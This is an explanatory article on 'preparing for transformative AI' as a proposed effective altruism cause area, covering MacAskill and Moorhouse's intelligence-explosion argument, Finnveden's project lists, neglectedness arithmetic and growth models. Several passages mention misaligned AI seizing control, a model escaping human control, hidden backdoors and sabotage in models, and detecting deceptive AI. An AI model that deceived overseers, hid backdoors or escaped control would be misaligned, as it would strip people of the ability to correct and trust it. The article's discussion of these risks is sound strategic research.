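# Preparing for transformative AI as a cause area in effective altruism

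## What the proposal says and where it came from

Preparing for transformative AI is a proposed cause area in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time, and then do it. Supporters think AI may change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, but much faster. They want people to start working now on the political, legal and moral decisions this change would require, alongside the technical work of keeping AI systems under control. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, is the proposal's most prominent advocate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, he called the area "AGI preparedness".

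### How effective altruists compare causes

A cause area is a problem or family of problems, such as malaria or factory farming, that effective altruists compare with others when they decide where to put money and work. Multicore and Ravid, in *Cause Prioritization*, describe this comparison as research into which causes offer the most benefit for the marginal investment. The marginal investment is the next dollar or year of work, given everything that others already do.

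The usual method considers a problem's scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and tractability (how far extra work helps). 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates scale with the physicist David MacKay's estimate that if nobody in Britain ever left a phone charger plugged in again, people there would save at most 0.01% of their energy use. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find less to do. A large, neglected problem can still be a poor choice if nobody knows how to make progress on it, or if the obvious remedy backfires. For example, Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders life in jail, probably led them to commit more crimes.

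80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these ideas into quantities (with "solvability" as its word for tractability):

- scale: the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem
- tractability: the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one more person or dollar amounts to

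Multiplying the three factors cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the good that one more person or dollar does. In an invented example, solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, and 100 people already work on it. One newcomer raises the effort by 1%, solves about 0.01% of the problem and does 0.1 units of good. If only ten people worked on it, the same newcomer would do 1 unit. The case for preparation depends heavily on this effect, since its advocates say that hardly anyone works on most of the problems it covers.

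80,000 Hours warns of a weakness in the method that matters a good deal for a proposal this broad: a well-chosen narrow problem will usually beat a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", which contains it. *Why cause area as the unit of analysis* adds that a cause's supporters could define it narrowly when critics attack and broaden it again afterwards. The same post notes that in 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt had found at least two meanings of "cause area", a goal and a cluster of related activities. "Preparing for transformative AI" covers both software for negotiators and property law in outer space, and a donor would learn little about either from a score for the whole label.

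### The main terms

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed test, an AI system would probably qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if, at roughly the cost of human workers, it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons could count too, if they became advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition. Because the definition depends on a system's effects, a system could qualify while lacking many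 abilities that people have.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, by contrast, are levels of ability. AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and includes learning new skills among the tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task.

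An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress once AI does most of the research that improves AI and other technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse's benchmark is a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Older writers often call much the same upheaval "the singularity". In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity grows without limit, and Karnofsky uses the word in a similar sense in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes. He writes that standard models of economic growth imply an "economic singularity" if some technology could fully automate innovation, because more resources would yield more ideas, more ideas would yield more resources, and productivity would go to infinity this century. "Intelligence explosion" is the better term here because the case for preparation requires only that change outpace human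 institutions, not that growth be infinite.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals they are meant to pursue. Alignment researchers most want to prevent AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from humanity.

### How the proposal developed

Concerns about advanced AI that go beyond misalignment are older than the proposal. Karnofsky had argued in a series of essays, *The Most Important Century*, that AI could speed up science so much that people alive today would shape a civilisation lasting far into the future. His Cold Takes overview lists factors that might make that go well or badly. Besides misaligned AI, these are imbalances of power between countries or coalitions, how people use early AI systems, new forms of digital life, laws and norms that might persist through the change, and the speed of the change.

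That list includes most of what MacAskill would later recommend. Karnofsky nevertheless kept misaligned AI at the top because of tractability. He wished that more people were thinking about the other issues, but he found it very hard to say in advance what would be desirable in a radically different future, such as which digital entities should have rights. He felt confident of only two broad ideas: that it would be bad if AI systems defeated humanity, and that it would be good if good decision-makers made the key decisions.

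In January 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden published lists of projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrived within about ten years, leaving out those mainly about controlling or aligning it. In mid-2024 MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought, a small group that researches macrostrategy, meaning which large-scale problems matter most for the long-term future and in what order to tackle them. Others were working along similar lines. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) starts from the possibility that humanity solves alignment but still suffers a catastrophe, because people build AI-enabled weapons or deploy powerful systems recklessly.

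MacAskill came round to this view slowly. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once written sceptically about the idea that the present is an unusually important time, but that the pace of AI progress had changed his mind. In 2012 and 2013 he also sat in on the seminars for *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and found them "pie-in-the-sky". The book went on to shape the debate about misaligned AI, and he now hopes that early conceptual work could do as much for other problems. One success is weak evidence for that, since people may well forget similar seminars that had no influence.

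Moorhouse and MacAskill announced *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on 11 March 2025 and presented it as the high-level agenda for Forethought's work. They argue against a view they call "all or nothing", on which humanity either fails to align AI and permanently loses power, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve everything else. They think an intelligence explosion would bring "grand challenges", their term for developments that force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. These include AI takeover, takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings, claims on resources in space, and the effect of AI on a society's ability to reason. They argue that aligned superintelligence could handle some of these challenges, but that others will arrive before it does.

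### MacAskill's "third way"

Seven months after the paper, MacAskill (2025) asked in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* how the effective altruism movement should respond. He had met people who saw it as a legacy movement that had been useful for spotting the importance of AI and could now fade away. He had also sensed a wish to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed a "third way", in which effective altruism takes on the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, as a major focus but "far from the only focus".

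He gives the current menu of causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk (chiefly the risk of catastrophic pandemics) and "meta", which is work on effective altruism itself. He keeps all five and adds eleven:

- AI character, meaning the dispositions a developer gives an AI system, such as honesty or refusing to help seize power
- AI welfare and digital minds, the latter being AI systems or simulated people that might have morally important interests
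- the economic and political rights of AIs
- AI-driven persuasion and epistemic disruption, that is, damage to people's ability to find out what is true
- AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination
- the risk of human coups that AI makes possible
- the preservation of democracy
- gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their own societies bit by bit, without any sudden takeover
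- space governance
- s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale
- macrostrategy

MacAskill calls the list illustrative, puts it in no order of priority and does not expect its items to get equal weight. He gave a shorter list of six areas in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*. Those areas mostly overlap with the ones above, but the shorter list has a separate entry for the governance of the projects that build superintelligence.

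He also suggests rough shares, each qualified with "maybe". About 30% or more of the content of effective altruist courses would cover causes beyond AI safety, biorisk, animal welfare and global health. About 50% of the movement's online debate would be about making the transition go well. About 15% of people would work primarily on causes outside those four, rising to 30% or more over time, and half or more would consider moving into such work within a few years. The figures for courses and people exclude AI safety, while the figure for debate covers the whole transition, which presumably includes it. MacAskill sets the debate figure higher because he finds the newer ideas fresher and because writing about AI already draws more interest.

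Readers of his drafts thought his position was more extreme than it is, so he clarified that he does not think effective altruists should go "all in" on AGI preparedness. He thinks people should work out for themselves where they can do the most good, and he expects many to disagree with him. He sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years, and he wants a movement that could cope with that. He treats even his own focus as a plan for the next five years. The new areas also have few organisations or fellowships that could take people on, which reminds him of work on AI takeover and biorisk around 2014. He thinks most interested people will have to follow other careers for some time and watch for an opening.

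In 2026 Forethought focused more on things people could build. Its page on MacAskill lists an article with Davidson on the importance of AI character and one with Moorhouse on concrete projects in AGI preparedness, both from March. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, also from Forethought, describes eight projects in rough order of enthusiasm, starting with an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems. Some are close to ordinary AI safety work, such as checking models for sabotage and hidden backdoors, or brokering deals with models that might be misaligned.

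### The argument in four premises

The paper and the post together supply an argument with four premises:

1. Change may come fast.
2. It brings decisions that alignment alone does not settle.
3. People must do some of the work on those decisions beforehand.
4. That work is worth more at the margin than the alternatives.

The claim about speed is only that fast change is likely enough to plan for, even for someone who doesn't expect it. The claim about alignment rests on cases where an AI system does exactly what someone wants and problems remain. An obedient system could help its owner seize power, and a parliament would still have to decide whether digital minds should vote.

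Some real problems can be left until better help is available, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that others must be worked on early. They say that reforming slow-moving institutions and reaching agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion.

Even if all of this is true, preparation could still be a poor use of the next person's career. The fourth premise makes it a rival to other causes, and here MacAskill disagrees with Karnofsky's earlier ranking. MacAskill thinks the AI-related areas outside technical alignment and biorisk are, taken together, at least as important as those two, and that people who enter them will generally do more good than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance. He gives fairly concrete evidence that these areas are neglected. AI safety has an established pipeline of fellowships,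 and some employers offer starting pay on the order of $1 million a year including equity, while for many of the other areas the pipeline is "almost nonexistent". He gives no estimate to support his judgement about scale, and he says little about tractability that would answer Karnofsky's doubt.

He also concedes that the case looks very weak to anyone who thinks AI takeover is highly probable, since to them reducing that risk is essentially all that matters. But he reports that several people who think takeover is much more likely than he does agree, to varying degrees, that the other areas are important. He does not name them, and they could think an area is important without thinking the next person should work on it.

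## Which actions count as preparation

To know how many people already work on preparation, a donor has to know which projects count. Lukas Finnveden's series *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), now hosted by Forethought, is a good place to start because its criteria are explicit. The projects are especially valuable if transformative AI arrives within about ten years, and alignment is not their main purpose. Finnveden adds that most of them would be valuable even if everyone were certain of getting aligned AI.

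### Finnveden's criteria and categories

Finnveden's ten-year criterion requires a project to do clearly more good if transformative AI arrives within ten years than if it does not. It sets no minimum for the probability of arrival, so a sceptic can agree that a project is preparation and still decline to fund it. For example, a hypothetical project might do 100 units of good if AI arrives within ten years and 5 if it doesn't, while a rival does 20 either way. If the probability of arrival is 10%, the first project's expected value is 14.5 units, so the rival is better. At 50%, its expected value is 52.5 units, so it is better than the rival.

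Some projects are less valuable if AGI arrives sooner. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill accepts that work on the wider AI causes does less good if AGI is only about three years away. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate would do little good in that case, but much more if AGI were eight years away.

The criterion about alignment concerns a project's main purpose. A useful check is to ask how valuable the project would be if alignment were guaranteed. Rules for how governments should share power after AGI would keep nearly all their value, while a method for detecting deceptive AI systems would lose most of it. Finnveden does not apply this check strictly, since he also includes some projects that would be especially valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable.

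His projects fall into five categories, and he names a favourite or especially promising project in each:

- Governance during explosive growth: write norms for how states and AI companies should act when an intelligence explosion is possible.
- Epistemics, meaning how well people reach true and considered beliefs: found an organisation that starts using AI now to investigate important questions.
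- Sentience and rights of digital minds: take existing ideas for what AI companies could do and add enough detail to make them easy to carry out.
- Backup plans for misaligned AI: study how training shapes a model's personality, so that a system which escapes human control is at least less spiteful.
- Cooperative AI, which aims to help people and AI systems bargain without conflict: give language models "surrogate goals".

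An AI system with a surrogate goal also cares about something it didn't originally value, chosen so that threats against the system will target it. If bargaining fails and the other side carries out its threat, it harms the surrogate instead of what the system originally valued.

Backup plans are the hardest of the five to separate from alignment. In the last article of the series, *Project Ideas: Backup Plans & Cooperative AI* (2024), Finnveden suggests testing whether models trained only on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, differ in spitefulness from models that also train on cooperative games. He notes that this research might find training methods that make models accept human correction, which would help alignment directly, or it might fail at that and still change other traits. He thinks the chance to influence many traits makes the research more exciting,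 by a factor closer to three than to a hundred.

If alignment were guaranteed, there would be little reason for a backup plan. The category therefore fits Finnveden's wording but fails the check, and for most purposes it belongs with work on AI takeover.

### Where other writers draw the line

Other lists cover much the same ground with different boundaries. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a forum post from 2024, covers everything except keeping AI under human control. It includes technical work on making AI systems wiser, for example by training them on difficult, high-stakes philosophical questions. That work seems most important if humans stay in control, and the post leaves open whether it would do good or harm if they don't. The post also includes work that could matter even if humans lose control, such as giving AI systems preferences that other intelligent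 beings can easily live with.

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens uses "post-alignment problems" to mean all the existential problems that AI may bring even if people solve alignment. His examples include misuse, permanent mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment and moral error. He doubts that research can solve these problems in time. The term excludes backup plans, which matter only if alignment fails.

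MacAskill and Moorhouse draw the widest boundary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover as one grand challenge among many, so alignment research is part of AGI preparedness. For something to qualify as a grand challenge, decisions about it must change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. Nobody can measure this, but a challenge can clearly qualify without threatening extinction. Their example is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. In a later post, MacAskill uses the term "non-takeover AGI preparedness" when he wants to leave alignment out.

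The narrow definition used from here on follows Finnveden but applies the check about guaranteed alignment more strictly. Under this definition, preparation is work done before transformative AI arrives, mainly to improve the decisions people will have to make because of it. Much of the work's value must come from the chance that transformative AI arrives soon, and the work must still be worth doing if alignment succeeds. To count as part of a cause area, it must also aim to benefit people (or digital minds) other than the person doing it. The broad definition covers everything people do in advance to make the transition go well.

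### Activities that resemble preparation

Preparation deals with the decisions that would remain even if nobody had to worry about AI takeover, but the same project can help with both preparation and preventing takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that giving digital beings rights to hold property and make contracts could prevent serious injustice and give AI systems peaceful alternatives to seizing power, though they warn that some rights might make takeover easier. Research on such rights counts as preparation because the concern about injustice would remain even if alignment were guaranteed.

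Efforts to change when transformative AI arrives, or how fast it develops, are harder to separate from preparation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes slowing the intelligence explosion among its proposals for AGI preparedness. One suggested way to do this is to start the explosion earlier, because faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so change at the peak might be slower. People who share the goal of slowing the explosion could therefore either campaign for delay or try to speed up research.

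Delay gives people more time to prepare, but someone still has to use that time. Dickens favours a pause but doubts that people would use one to solve problems such as AI welfare, because most don't care about such topics. That is a good reason to count campaigns over the timing of AI separately from preparation. Drafting the terms of a pause so that leaders have a workable option in a crisis is closer to preparation, since it improves a later decision without requiring delay now.

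Adaptation means responding to the change once it has come. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Choosing the trigger and planning what should follow is preparation, while carrying out the plan is adaptation. It will often be hard to say whether the change has come, because AI may transform research years before it transforms courts or parliaments.

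*Which questions can't we punt?*, a post on which AI strategy research to do first, suggests that the early period ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. The post's rough guess for that date is five years from now, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years. This marker suits researchers better than governments, since a civil service could still be unready when research capacity has grown a hundredfold.

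### Personal preparation

Some effective altruist writers use "preparing for AGI" to mean protecting oneself. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommends getting to know well-informed people, following AI trends and building up large savings in case wages collapse. He also thinks that certain investments and long-term fixed-rate debt could pay off in an AI-driven boom, and that it may help to be a citizen of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) adds skills, resilience and "information hygiene". *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* is for people who expect AGI within a decade and wonder what to change in their daily lives.

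The financial advice is uncertain even as personal planning. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one suggestion is to buy AGI-related shares as a hedge against losing a job to automation. Another is that being able to change direction quickly would be worth more than savings. The discussion of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* raises the possibility that money will matter less after AGI. If goods are abundant, people might need less money to satisfy their wants, and new policies might limit what owners of capital can do with their wealth.

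*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?* recommends spending much less effort, perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds, and then returning to preventing the bad outcomes. It argues that individual precautions help only in disasters that are severe but survivable, and that the main candidates are AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks. If misaligned AI kills everyone, even a luxurious bunker won't help, and if life goes on much as before, there is little to prepare for. The post favours measures that are cheap, useful in many situations and don't depend on predicting exactly what will happen.

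Most personal preparation is sensible, but it does not belong in a cause area because it does little for anyone else. Becoming a citizen of a country that controls AGI gives one person a share of its wealth, but it does not lead the country to share that wealth more widely. Buying shares in an AI company mostly changes who receives the gains.

Savings can have altruistic value when they free someone to act. MacAskill gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up a large fraction of his family's wealth so he could speak freely. Someone with savings can more easily take that sort of risk, or accept a low-paid job in a field that hardly exists yet. A better understanding of AI may also help a person choose useful work. In these cases, the work would count as preparation, but the savings or knowledge that made it possible would not. Career choices can likewise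 benefit mainly oneself or others. Learning a trade that robots will be slow to master protects a worker's income, while learning space law to advise treaty negotiators could benefit many other people.

### Hard cases

The table shows which of eight actions count as preparation under each definition. "Yes" means only that an action fits the definition, not that it is a good use of money.

| Action | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Reason |
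|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | No | Yes | Its main purpose is to align AI, and guaranteed alignment would remove the need for it. |
| Pandemic defence | Sometimes | Yes | It counts under the narrow definition when the prospect of AI-designed pathogens determines what people build, or how soon. |
| Campaigning for a pause | No | Yes | It changes the timetable and leaves the later decisions still to be worked out. |
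| Searching for drug candidates by hand | No | No | Fast AI drug discovery would make the work less valuable. |
| Training civil servants to use AI | Yes | Yes | Officials will need the skill when decisions come quickly, even if every AI system is aligned. |
| Buying malaria nets | No | No | Nets save lives now, and their value does not depend on AI arriving soon. |
| Investing money to donate later | Not by itself | Not by itself | The result depends on what the money eventually buys, and when. |
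| Drafting a space treaty | Yes | Yes | Alignment would not settle who may claim resources in space, and early rules may set precedents. |

The drug example comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Finding a drug candidate today helps patients until AI arrives that can search much faster. The AI's output would then far exceed the early work. In the symbols above, V₁ is smaller than V₀. A project can therefore be the opposite of preparation even if it involves technology that AI will transform.

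Malaria nets fail the test for a different reason. The case for them is that children could die this year without them, which can still convince someone who expects AGI soon. Other work on global poverty can count as preparation. MacAskill suggests planning how the AI transition could benefit the poor as much as possible, and this planning would be worth much less if no transition came.

Pandemic defence is hard to classify because the reasons for it overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse want more stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that track new pathogens, and ultraviolet light (far-UVC) to disinfect indoor air. All of this would help against a natural pandemic. If a city would buy the same equipment at the same time without any concern about AI, there is no point in counting the purchase as preparation for AI. But if the threat of AI-designed pathogens leads the city to buy it ten years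 earlier, much of the value of those ten years comes from preparing for AI. MacAskill lists biorisk as a separate cause, which avoids counting the same work twice.

A donor who invests now and gives later might do very well if AI arrives soon. MacAskill thinks that transformative AI within ten years could make shares exposed to AI worth ten or more times as much in real terms. He also expects that charities will be able to buy AI labour in place of some staff, making it easier to turn money into work. But a donor who waits too long may miss the chance to influence decisions. Spending the money later on malaria nets or alignment research is also not preparation under the narrow definition. An investment fund counts as preparation only if its owner has a definite plan to spend it on preparatory work while that work can still help.

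The space treaty counts under both definitions, although people disagree about whether to work on it now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027 and think the terms could last into an intelligence explosion. They base this mostly on personal correspondence with senior international civil servants, along with a paper from the UN's space office. *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends postponing questions about space governance unless there is an active reason to take them up early. A real negotiation in 2027 would be a reason to take up some of them, such as asteroid mining, but would not justify detailed work today on how to divide up galaxies.

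### How the definition affects neglectedness

To show that preparation is neglected, MacAskill contrasts it with AI safety in fellowships and pay, but this evidence applies mainly to the narrow definition. Dickens similarly says that AI companies are actively working on alignment but ignoring post-alignment problems, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on some of them, such as AI welfare. Under the broad definition, all the alignment staff count as already working on the cause, as do many pandemic specialists and the people MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as working on AI misinformation or on speeding up AI's economic benefits.

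Under the 80,000 Hours formula, the choice of definition can greatly change the estimated value of adding one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work on preparation in the narrow sense and 1,900 on alignment. Solving either problem would do 1,000 units of good, and doubling the effort on either would solve 1% of it. A newcomer to preparation then does 0.1 units of good, while a newcomer to alignment does about 0.005. The broad definition combines the two into one problem worth 2,000 units with 2,000 people working on it, so a newcomer appears to do 0.01 units.

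All three figures follow correctly from the assumptions. They differ only because the formula averages over different groups. The broad figure is an average for newcomers distributed like the existing workers, with 95% going into alignment. It makes preparation look a tenth as promising as it is in this example, and alignment nearly twice as promising. A funder makes the reverse mistake by calling the broad cause neglected because almost nobody studies digital rights, and then giving the money to an alignment team.

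Areas of preparation other than alignment are not necessarily neglected. MacAskill's list includes the preservation of democracy, and many organisations already defend elections and courts without giving much thought to AGI. The narrow definition excludes most of their work because its value does not depend on AI arriving soon. That work may still reduce how much a newcomer can contribute, since a strong court can resist an AI-assisted seizure of power regardless of why people defended it. A count of the people working on a problem should therefore include everyone whose work would help solve it, even those who would not call it preparation for AI.

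## Whether change could come fast enough to need preparation

If AI changes society slowly, governments can deal with most problems as they come up, and there is much less reason to prepare. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, unless countries agree to slow down. That period would begin soon after AI systems can collectively match the world's human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI's contribution to research could grow, and then how much new technology the research would produce. Their inputs date from March 2025, and some now need revising.

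### How fast AI research effort could grow

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4% in their calculations. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. This effort grows as models of a given ability need less computing power to run, and as developers get more computing power to run them.

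MacAskill and Moorhouse use trends in training to estimate how quickly AI models are becoming cheaper to run. Developers were increasing the computing power in their largest training runs by about 4.5 times a year, while better algorithms each year cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third. Together these raised "effective training compute" more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for simplicity that the whole gain goes into making equally able models cheaper to run, though developers can also use it to build smarter ones. Prices fell at roughly that rate. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short chunks of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Computing power for running models was growing by about 2.5 times a year, and multiplying this by 10 gives their overall figure of 25 times a year.

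At 2,400% annual growth, AI research effort doubles about every 11 weeks, while human research effort, growing 4% a year, takes about 18 years to double. The paper's claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster is the ratio of these two growth rates.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25 an underestimate, partly because it ignores the option of running smarter models. It also leaves out improvements developers make after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools, which could raise the figure to 75. But one of their footnotes supports a lower number. If a developer saves money by training a smaller model, doubling its running efficiency takes about four times the effective training compute. A tenfold training gain would then make models only about three times cheaper to run, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year. The fall in prices fits the higher estimate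 better, and even eightfold growth is far faster than 4%.

These rates can't last, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how far each trend could go in ten years. They think training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into limits such as the supply of electricity. If algorithms keep improving in proportion, they would become about 1,000 times more efficient. Computing power for running models would also grow 10,000-fold. Multiplying the three gives 10⁴ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10¹¹, or a hundred billion.

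Growth could be faster with a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI and the better AI then finds further improvements, without extra hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that such a loop would make progress accelerate. They assume the loop would add another factor of a million. Their text gives the resulting total as 10¹⁶, but the factors multiply to 10¹⁷, the figure in their summary table.

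Both totals count from 2025. The effect on technology depends more on growth after AI research effort matches human research effort, and the paper gives two further scenarios for the decade after that point. In the conservative one, training runs have already stopped growing and there is no feedback loop.

| Growth over ten years | From 2025, no loop | From 2025, with loop | After parity, conservative | After parity, aggressive |
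|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | none | 10³ |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10³ | 10⁹ | 10⁴ | 10⁷ |
| Computing power for running models | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10⁴ |
| AI research effort | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| Average growth per year | 13x | 50x | 5x | 25x |

The last two columns apply only if AI reaches parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this likely within two decades and quite possible within one. Their evidence included a benchmark on which AI systems matched experts at improving machine-learning code when both had up to about four hours. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem. The same models still do badly at complex debugging. Benchmarks also leave out much of a researcher's job, such as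 choosing which questions to pursue.

### From research effort to new technology

Ten million times as much research would not produce ten million times as much technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard type of formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. The exponent −2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With these values, 4% annual growth in research effort sustains 1.25% annual growth in productivity, which raises productivity about 3.5-fold over a century.

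Fitting the same gain into ten years requires 12.5% growth a year. Research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The total increase needed is therefore roughly 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, research effort increases ten-million-fold, which under the formula produces more than 300 years of progress.

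This calculation counts only thinking, but most science also needs laboratories, materials and people to run the experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also try giving thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs, which they hold fixed, a weight of 30%. This raises the required increase to about 7,000-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, and the increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

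### Slow experiments and slow institutions

The version with physical inputs still assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, although at a worsening rate. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many researchers analyse it. In a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a formula in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel. With this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% to just under 20% a year. That is more than a tenfold speed-up, but the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this model the case "no longer seems clear".

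The concession is important, although it appears only in a footnote. In the same model, even the aggressive scenario's 10¹⁴ raises growth only to about 38%. Whether a century of progress fits into a decade would then depend much more on how much research can run in parallel than on how fast AI improves. Trammell returned to this constraint in a July 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI.

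MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to staff them. These replies are plausible for materials science or computational biology, but weaker for drug trials in people.

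They also point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. This makes the claim about a century of progress easier to defend but weakens its link to preparation, because a century of mathematics in ten years would not by itself bring new weapons or a race for resources in space. Cunningham and colleagues also think that uneven progress is more likely in the near term, with the fastest gains in work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics. In that case, preparing for problems that arise from software is more urgent than preparing for those that need factories and rockets.

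Institutions can also hold technology back. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a similar worry about factories by arguing that a country willing to waive its permitting rules could outgrow the rest. They may be right about countries competing for power, but their argument also implies that rapid growth depends partly on political choices.

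### Why speed itself causes trouble

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates what such a decade might feel like by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, starting in 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. During the missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

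Speeding up technology causes trouble when human thought and institutions keep their old pace. If everything sped up equally, people would notice no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the thought experiment, in which technology develops on its historical schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a recent example of an institution with a fixed pace, they cite the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice.

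The 31-hour crisis is probably the least realistic part of the thought experiment. Faster research would not make Soviet ships cross the Atlantic ten times as quickly, and the two governments could still have taken 13 days to negotiate. A better reason for concern is how little experience leaders would have had with nuclear weapons. They actually had 17 years between Hiroshima and the crisis to learn how to live with them, but in the compressed version they would have had less than two, and then a close call more than once a year.

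Cunningham and colleagues identify other risks of rapid progress. Workers may find it harder to adjust when many jobs change at once. Political elites might use a temporary burst of power to capture institutions before anyone can respond. A company or country with a small technical lead could become far more powerful than its rivals. Even a threefold acceleration, which falls well short of a century of progress in a decade, could cause milder versions of these problems.

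### What the 2026 evidence changes

The growth rates behind the 2025 calculation have mostly held up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold growth MacAskill and Moorhouse used for the computing power available to run models. The older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year covers only the first stage of training. Newer estimates for the whole training process are 3.5 and 10 times a year. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010, but little public data is available on models released since 2024.

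The evidence on how algorithms improve is less favourable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most recent algorithmic gains have been larger for big training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute fails to keep up with them. This particularly weakens the case for the conservative scenario, which assumes that algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient even though training runs stop growing. If those improvements had no effect, AI research effort would grow only 1,000-fold, from the extra computing power for running models. That would be enough for a century of progress in a decade under the simple formula, but not if the need for physical inputs raises the required growth to 10,000-fold.

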